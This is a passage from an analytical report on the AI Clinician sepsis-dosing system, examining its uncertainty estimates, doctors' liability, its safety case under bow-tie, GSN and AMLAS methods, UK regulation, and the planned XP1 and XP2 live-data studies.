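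The clustering algorithm assigns every patient to the nearest of the 750 states, however far away it is. A patient unlike anybody in the Boston records would therefore receive the advice for a familiar state, along with its low uncertainty. Reporting the distance between the patient and the centre of the state would be a simple remedy. Other systems feed measurements directly into a neural network, and a common type of network can give arbitrary uncertainty estimates for extreme inputs, according to *Disentangling Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty in Reinforcement Learning* (2022). In a hospital, such inputs often come from typing errors or the sickest patients.

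### Before a system can ask for help

A level 3 system has to alert a doctor before it gives a dangerous dose. Just to match the doctors in the simulation, it would have to catch about four in five unsafe doses, and nobody would check the ones it missed. Developers could reach any catch rate by making the system send more alerts, but a system that sends alerts for most doses is effectively operating at level 2. They would therefore need to report how many unsafe doses trigger an alert and how many safe ones do.

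Epistemic uncertainty estimates would probably not flag the AI Clinician's most common unsafe choice, which is to leave very low blood pressure almost untreated. Doctors often did the same in the Boston records, so the system has many examples of that choice and its estimated uncertainty is likely to be low. The safety penalties introduced in 2022 address that choice, but not doses with too few examples in the data. The two methods therefore complement each other, but the project does not seem to have combined them. The 2021 uncertainty study used no safety penalties, the 2022 retraining study reported no uncertainty estimates, and the University of York lists them as separate papers.

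Networks can also agree on a wrong recommendation. Nanayakkara and colleagues trained a set of networks on different samples of the patients and tried recommending a vasopressor only when a required share of the networks agreed. The policy still consistently recommended vasopressors for patients close to death, while doctors gave them about 40% of the time. The researchers point out that some families had decided against further treatment and that the data did not record this. All the networks learned from records that lacked this information, so their agreement could not show that it was missing.

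Festor and colleagues suggest that uncertainty estimates could let doctors concentrate on the least certain patients, leaving the others "under the care" of the AI. This is level 3 autonomy, and the evidence for it is much weaker than the evidence for showing a confidence score to a doctor who makes every decision. *The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare* (2025) also proposes handing some cases to an AI, but under set criteria, and its example is a tool for examining tissue samples, which can wait for a second look. Because a patient on norepinephrine may have only minutes, a level 3 dosing system would also need a safe dose to give until the doctor arrives. The natural choice, keeping the current dose, would be wrong for a patient whose blood pressure is collapsing.

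### Who answers for the advice

At level 1 the doctor is responsible for the final dose. Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024) object in *Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence* that this can make doctors answer for errors they had little power to prevent. A "liability sink" is someone who takes the blame for a system that other people designed, bought and approved. Two of those colleagues, Jia and Habli, had also helped to write the levels of autonomy.

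The objection rests partly on English law. NHS guidance requires a healthcare professional to make the final decision and says they may be legally accountable for it. A patient harmed by a bad dose can sue for negligence, and the hospital, as the employer, normally pays if the doctor was at fault. Suing the developer is much harder, because the patient would have to identify and prove a defect in a program that even its makers may not fully understand, and the Consumer Protection Act 1987 does not seem to cover software supplied without hardware. A doctor who lost the case could seek a contribution from the developer, but would also have to prove the defect, and the developer's contract may rule out such a claim.

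*Artificial intelligence in clinical decision‐making* argues that blame matters even if the hospital pays, because a lawsuit can damage a doctor professionally and personally, and because developers who are never liable have less reason to fix their systems. Lawton and colleagues add that doctors involved in harming a patient can suffer depression or post-traumatic stress. Doctors usually cope partly by learning from the mistake, which is difficult when nobody can explain the AI's advice.

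Habli and colleagues examined the moral side of the question in 2020. Many philosophers hold that people are responsible for an action only if they controlled it and understood well enough what they were doing. A doctor who accepts the AI Clinician's dose meets both conditions for the decision to accept it, but not for the reasoning that produced the dose. Habli's team concluded that nobody involved fully meets both conditions for the recommendation, and that developers and safety engineers should share the accountability.

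Whether this is unfair to the doctor depends on the error. Any intensive-care doctor knows that stopping norepinephrine abruptly is dangerous, and can fairly be blamed for accepting advice to do so. Blame is less fair if the system recommends 848 mL of fluid because six patients who received that amount survived. The screen would not show how few patients the recommendation was based on, and no textbook gives the right amount. Blaming the doctor would also do little to prevent similar errors, since only the developers could have known how little evidence there was.

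Even so, there is a good case for keeping a doctor in charge. A doctor may know things that the electronic record doesn't contain, such as that a patient is swollen with fluid or that the family has asked for comfort care. Doctors also caught most of the unsafe advice in the simulation, and no automatic alert has been shown to do as well. Removing them from routine decisions might not protect them from blame. Lawton and colleagues note that in many Tesla crashes the self-driving system handed back control less than a second before the impact, yet the driver would probably still be liable under British law. A doctor could be in the same position if a level 3 system called them too late.

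Lawton's team would keep the final decision with the doctor. Instead of recommending one treatment, the system could predict the results of several, and the doctor and patient would discuss which to choose. Gottesman and colleagues similarly favour showing several options with a level of confidence for each. Either approach would give doctors a more familiar role but may not lead to better doses, because the predictions would come from the same model as the recommendations and contain the same errors. The system could also show how many patients in the same state had received the dose and how many of them survived, because a doctor can judge "six out of six" without understanding the algorithm.

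## Building the safety case and testing on live hospital data

A safety case has to connect test results to a claim that the system is safe enough for a stated use. Jia and colleagues published one for the York model in 2021, but they completed the argument for only one hazard, the sudden change in vasopressor dose. Festor and colleagues applied parts of AMLAS, York's method for building such cases, to the AI Clinician, but left out data management and testing in hospitals. The Imperial team planned two studies on live hospital data, XP1 and XP2, but no results from either are public.

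### A bow-tie for the sudden dose change

A bow-tie diagram has an unwanted event at its centre. Lines connect each possible cause (a "threat") on the left to the event, and the event to each possible harm on the right. Each barrier on a line groups one or more specific controls. A line without a barrier shows a cause or harm that nobody has dealt with.

Jia and colleagues drew two linked bow-tie diagrams. The first centres on the model recommending a sharp change in dose, and its threats are the five causes inside the model. The second centres on the sudden change reaching the patient, and the model's bad recommendation is one of several threats, alongside causes such as a kinked line.

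An unsuitable cost function, for example, could lead the model to recommend large jumps in dose. The diagram shows three controls against this: two design choices, including the new penalty on large jumps, and the evaluation after training. If a jump gets past all three, an explanation of the model's advice may still help the doctor reject it, or a worried nurse may refer it back. For a kinked infusion line, the main barrier is the pump's alarm.

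The diagrams make gaps easy to spot because an assessor can check the threats against the 19 causes from the hazard analysis. But they don't show whether a barrier works. For example, the penalty has its own box even though its published formula gives training no usable signal. Evaluation is also shown as a barrier, and it can stop a bad model from reaching the ward, but unlike a pump alarm, it doesn't protect patients at the bedside once the model is in use.

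Barriers also protect less if they fail together. Suppose two barriers each miss 10% of bad recommendations. If their misses are unrelated, 1% get through both, but if they miss the same ones, 10% do. The doctor and the explanation shown to the doctor are likely to fail together, since a doctor too tired to question a dose is unlikely to study the reasons for it.

### The argument from the top down

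The safety case uses Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which draws an argument as a tree. Rectangles contain goals, the claims the case has to support. Each goal splits into smaller ones until the lowest goals rest on evidence, shown as circles. Other shapes give the context of a claim or the strategy for splitting it, and a diamond marks a part that still needs developing.

| Goal | Claim | Support |
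|---|---|---|
| G0 | The risk of giving fluids and vasopressors in sepsis is under control | G1 and G2 |
| G1 | The risk of giving vasopressors is under control | G3 and G4 |
| G2 | The risk of giving fluids is under control | **Undeveloped** |
| G3 | The risk of a sudden change in vasopressor dose is under control | G5 |
| G4 | The risks of the other five vasopressor hazards are under control | **Undeveloped** |
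| G5 | The barriers are diverse and effective | G6 to G11 |
| G6 | Clinicians and their training are a barrier | Existing practice |
| G7 | Evaluation of the model is a barrier | Counts of large jumps under the doctors and both policies |
| G8 | The model meets its design and development requirements | One sub-goal for each of R1 to R4 |
| G9 | The data come from suitable patients | Selection by the Sepsis-3 definition, and correction of outliers |
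| G10 | The model is interpretable | A chart of its most influential inputs |
| G11 | The infusion pump is a barrier | Existing equipment |

The team wrote "controlled" rather than "eliminated" because some risk always remains in treating sepsis. A goal with two subgoals holds only if both subgoals hold. Because G2 and G4 are undeveloped, the case does not establish G1 or G0, however good the evidence for G3 is.

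Jia and colleagues marked these gaps and expected to handle the other vasopressor hazards in a similar way, though each would still need its own evidence. The obvious test for "no vasopressor given" is to count how often the model leaves very low blood pressure untreated. Festor and colleagues did this in their scenario A, but for the AI Clinician, so the York model would need its own count.

The developed branch has weaknesses too. G7 rests on the comparison of 8% of patients with 3%, for which the team had set no limit in advance. Much of the evidence under G8 shows that the team took a step, such as adding the change in dose to the inputs, but not that the step worked. The 2021 case had no measurements of doctors to support G6, though a revised version could cite the Imperial simulation.

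### The chart behind the interpretability claim

The safety case includes G10 because the bow-tie relies on interpretability to help the doctor make the final decision. The evidence for G10 is the ranking of inputs described earlier. To produce the ranking, the team trained two random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, as simpler stand-ins. One predicted when doctors gave a vasopressor, and the other when the modified York policy recommended one.

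In both, the SOFA score ranked first, mean blood pressure ranked high, and readmission ranked low. The modified policy depended less on SOFA than the doctors did and gave more weight to other signs, such as the shock index (heart rate divided by systolic blood pressure), which earlier research had linked to the need for vasopressors.

The chart has little to do with the hazard in the safety case. The stand-ins predicted only whether a patient would get any vasopressor, so 0.04 and 0.786 µg/kg/min counted as the same answer. A doctor who sees the model's recommended dose rise from the first to the second needs to know why, and the chart doesn't explain it.

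The ranking also doesn't show the direction of each variable's effect. Blood pressure would rank as highly for a policy that gave vasopressors to patients with *high* blood pressure as it would for a sensible policy. SOFA's first place is partly circular, because the score includes points for being on a vasopressor. The ranking is also an average over all patients, so it doesn't show which variables mattered most for the patient the doctor is treating.

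At most, the chart supports the narrower claim that obviously irrelevant inputs do not drive the choice to use a vasopressor. Even this is uncertain, because Carey and colleagues found that such rankings changed between training runs. To support G10, the team would have to show that doctors reject more bad advice, but no more good advice, with the explanation than without it. The Imperial simulation did not make this comparison.

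### The six stages of AMLAS

York's method extends this kind of argument to the whole development of a machine-learning component. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, divide the work into six stages and 17 activities. Each stage ends with a piece of GSN argument, and the pieces together form the component's safety case. Engineers may repeat stages if a failed test requires changes to the data or the requirements. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), which applies AMLAS to a car's emergency braking for pedestrians, counts 34 pieces of evidence in a full case.

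The table compares the published AI Clinician work with each stage.

| Stage | What it calls for | AI Clinician work up to 2022 | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Safety requirements for the component, based on the hazards of the whole system | Four hazardous scenarios from expert opinion and the literature | A hazard analysis of the workflow, and an acceptable level of risk |
| 2. Safety requirements | Measurable requirements for performance and robustness, which experts then check | Definitions that clinicians refined over several rounds | A maximum unsafe rate, and any requirement for faulty or missing inputs |
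| 3. Data management | Requirements for the data, and separate sets for development, internal testing and verification | Data preparation from 2018 | Data requirements based on the four scenarios |
| 4. Model learning | A model trained and tested against the safety requirements | Retraining with the 30-point penalty | A comparison of different penalties against a target |
| 5. Verification | Tests on data that developers did not use | The scenario tests, on the training records | Tests on separate patients |
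| 6. Deployment | Integration into the real system, and tests there | Nothing | All of it |

Festor and colleagues acknowledge that their project did not cover data management or testing in the field. They call their approach "necessary but not sufficient" and describe the original AI Clinician as a proof of concept that nobody should use as it is. They ran all four scenario tests on the records used to train the policies, so verification was also missing, although they do not list it as an omission.

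The lack of a stated level of acceptable risk affects every later stage. Hawkins and colleagues advise stating this level explicitly, and suggest deriving it from an existing system, a standard or the views of experts and users. Without it, nobody can decide whether unsafe advice at 1.9% of decision points is acceptable. A lower rate than the doctors' might serve as a criterion, but the team would have to argue that the doctors' rate is acceptable, and the same article calls those decisions hazardous.

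For data management, Festor and colleagues refer readers to the 2018 article, which described how the developers prepared the records. That cannot fill the gap, because AMLAS derives the data requirements from the safety requirements, and the team wrote the four scenarios years later. The guidance asks for data that are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced:

- **Relevance** is how well the data match the place of use. Hawkins and colleagues warn that models predicting deaths from COVID-19 in intensive care are highly sensitive to each hospital's admission criteria. The AI Clinician learned from Boston patients, and its first users would be in London.
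- **Completeness** is whether the data cover the situations the system will face. Only 661 of the 984,269 decision points fit scenario C, and a completeness requirement would have stated in advance how many were enough.
- **Accuracy** includes correct labels. The Boston records do not reliably show which patients had moved to comfort care, so some deliberate decisions look like mistakes.
- **Balance** is whether each important group is well represented. Hawkins and colleagues cite a kidney-injury model whose training data were 93.6% male.

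Some of the misfit comes from the method, which Jia, Habli and colleagues wrote mainly for supervised learning. They expected reinforcement learning to benefit most from the parts on requirements and data. Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues at York later adapted the method for reinforcement learning in *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025). They replace the three datasets with plans for training, testing and verification, because most reinforcement-learning programs learn by acting in a simulator. They also argue that engineers should judge whole sequences of actions, since it is hard to call a single action safe or unsafe.

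Their example is a simulated delivery vehicle that must reach its destination with a probability of at least 0.6 and spend no more than 20 time steps in unsafe zones. Separate datasets still make sense for the AI Clinician because it learned from fixed records, and no sepsis simulator is accurate enough to replace them. But the point about sequences still applies, because the four scenarios test one dose at a time. The sepsis requirements also lack numerical pass-or-fail thresholds like the vehicle's.

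### NHS standards and medical-device rules

In England, DCB0129 applies to the manufacturer of a health IT system and DCB0160 to the organisation that puts it into use. Both require a clinical safety case. If University College London Hospitals ran Imperial's software, for instance, Imperial would need a case for the product and the hospital would need one for its wards, staff and records. After workshops with two manufacturers, Laher, Brackstone and colleagues (2022) found in *Review of the Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems* that AMLAS fits these standards. Both companies tended to infer safety from accuracy without tracing it to hazards in the wider system. Their products flagged possible cancers and patients likely to need unplanned care, so the review is weaker evidence about software that recommends doses. NHS Digital's *Healthcare supplementary guidance for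 Assurance of Machine Learning* adds considerations specific to healthcare. Jia and colleagues used the 2018 edition of DCB0160, so a hospital preparing a case now should check for changes.

Medical-device law also applies. The EU's Medical Device Regulation puts software that informs treatment decisions in class IIa or higher, and in class III, the strictest, if a wrong decision could cause death or irreversible harm. A vasopressor adviser would probably be in class III. The EU AI Act will add duties on data and human oversight once its rules for high-risk systems take effect. Since June 2025, Great Britain has required manufacturers to monitor devices more closely after sale, which is close to the continuing assurance that Habli's team wanted. Regulators are still working out what to require of AI. One case study in the UK's *AI Airlock Sandbox Programme Report* concerns the trade-off between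 explainability and clinical performance. IMDRF's international draft, *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (2026), has separate sections on risk management, human oversight and data, topics similar to those in AMLAS.

### Two studies on live data

Hospitals can test a system without exposing patients to its advice by running it in "shadow mode", in which it processes real patients' data but their doctors do not see the results. Imperial planned to start this way with XP1 and then move to the bedside with XP2.

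| | XP1 | XP2 |
|---|---|---|
| Who sees the advice | Off-duty intensive-care doctors | Doctors at the bedside |
| How they see it | With batches of pseudonymised patient data | In real time, on a dedicated computer |
| Where | Imperial and University College London Hospitals | Three units at Imperial and one at University College London Hospitals |
| Target | 15 participants | 64 participants, doctors and patients together |
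| Planned dates | March 2022 to August 2024 | February to June 2023 |
| Last registry update | October 2023 | February 2023 |
| Published results | None | None |

The Health Research Authority's *AI Clinician XP1* dates the ethics committee's opinion to January 2022 and gives a planned study length of about 19 months. Some copies of the XP1 registry entry still list the study as recruiting, while Syfrah (2022), a website that republishes trial records, lists its status as unknown. Copies of Imperial College London's entry for XP2 also differ, with one listing the study as "not yet recruiting" and another as "unknown".

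These labels are compatible because the American registry that holds both entries changes a study's status to "unknown" when its completion date has passed and nobody has confirmed its status for two years. XP2 was therefore last confirmed as not yet started. Syfrah (2023) lists "first participant enrolled" as 28 February 2023, but Imperial submitted its last update four days earlier, so this can only be the planned start.

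XP1 probably did begin, because the XP2 entry, written in January 2023, describes it in the past tense. According to that entry, XP1 allowed the team to connect to live records and check the algorithm's safety in British patients. The team has not published the results of that check. The entries also do not specify whether the studies use the original policy, the retrained one or a later version, and a safety case for one would not automatically cover another.

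### Advice that the treating doctor never sees

XP1 could test whether the AI Clinician gets the data it needs. Researchers working with old records can fill in gaps and correct errors before the program runs, but on a live ward a blood result may arrive two hours after the sample, or the connection may fail. XP1 was meant to record three things that no test on the Boston records could have measured: what share of the essential data was available around the clock, how long each response took, and how often the system froze or dropped out.

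The study would also show what doctors think of the advice in current British cases. According to Imperial College London, each off-duty doctor gives their own doses before and after seeing the AI's, and rates its suggestion on a five-point scale. As in York's workflow, comparing the doctor's two sets of doses would show how much the advice changes them. XP1 excludes patients for whom doctors have ruled out vasopressors or who are not expected to survive 24 hours. Untreated low blood pressure in the remaining patients is therefore more likely to be a real problem than it was in the Boston records.

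But the off-duty doctors see data rather than the patient, and may miss the same things as the AI, such as swelling from too much fluid. Patients still receive the doses their treating doctors choose, so XP1 cannot show what would happen if they received the AI's doses. With only 15 participants, the study is large enough to find a broken data feed, but not to establish that unsafe advice is rare. Even if all 15 were patients and none received an unsafe recommendation, the true share of patients who would receive one could still be as high as 18%.

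### Advice at the bedside

XP2 would be the first of these studies in which the AI's advice could change a real patient's treatment. It is registered as observational, but doctors in the study would report whether they will change their prescription because of the AI. The developers would therefore need a safety case for this use before XP2 started, with the findings from XP1 as part of the evidence.

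Imperial College London describes XP2 as a feasibility test. It would show how often doctors use the system when they have other work to do, whether advice arrives in time to matter, and whether doctors act on it. Doctors would also say whether they would intervene if a machine were about to give the AI's dose, the question that ended the simulation. Two participants would give interviews afterwards. Nurses would not take part until later studies, although they adjust the drugs at the bedside.

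Bedside doctors can compare the advice with the actual patient, which no earlier test allowed. However, the team would learn little from XP2 about how often doctors miss unsafe advice, because at the retrained policy's rate only about four recommendations in 200 would be unsafe. The listed measurements also omit the dose a doctor intended before seeing the AI's. Without it, the team could not distinguish a doctor who followed the advice from one who had already chosen that dose.

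Neither study could show that the AI Clinician saves lives. The XP1 entry includes the developers' estimate that it could cut mortality by a relative 10%, or more than 1,000 deaths a year in the UK, but this comes from the retrospective evaluation. XP2 was meant to prepare for a large randomised trial that would test whether patients do better. If 30% of patients die under ordinary care, a trial would need about 7,000 patients for an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 27%. Few clinical decision aids reach even a first evaluation in practice, according to *Evaluating AI-based comprehensive clinical decision support for sepsis and ARDS* (2025), the protocol for a study of a different intensive-care system.
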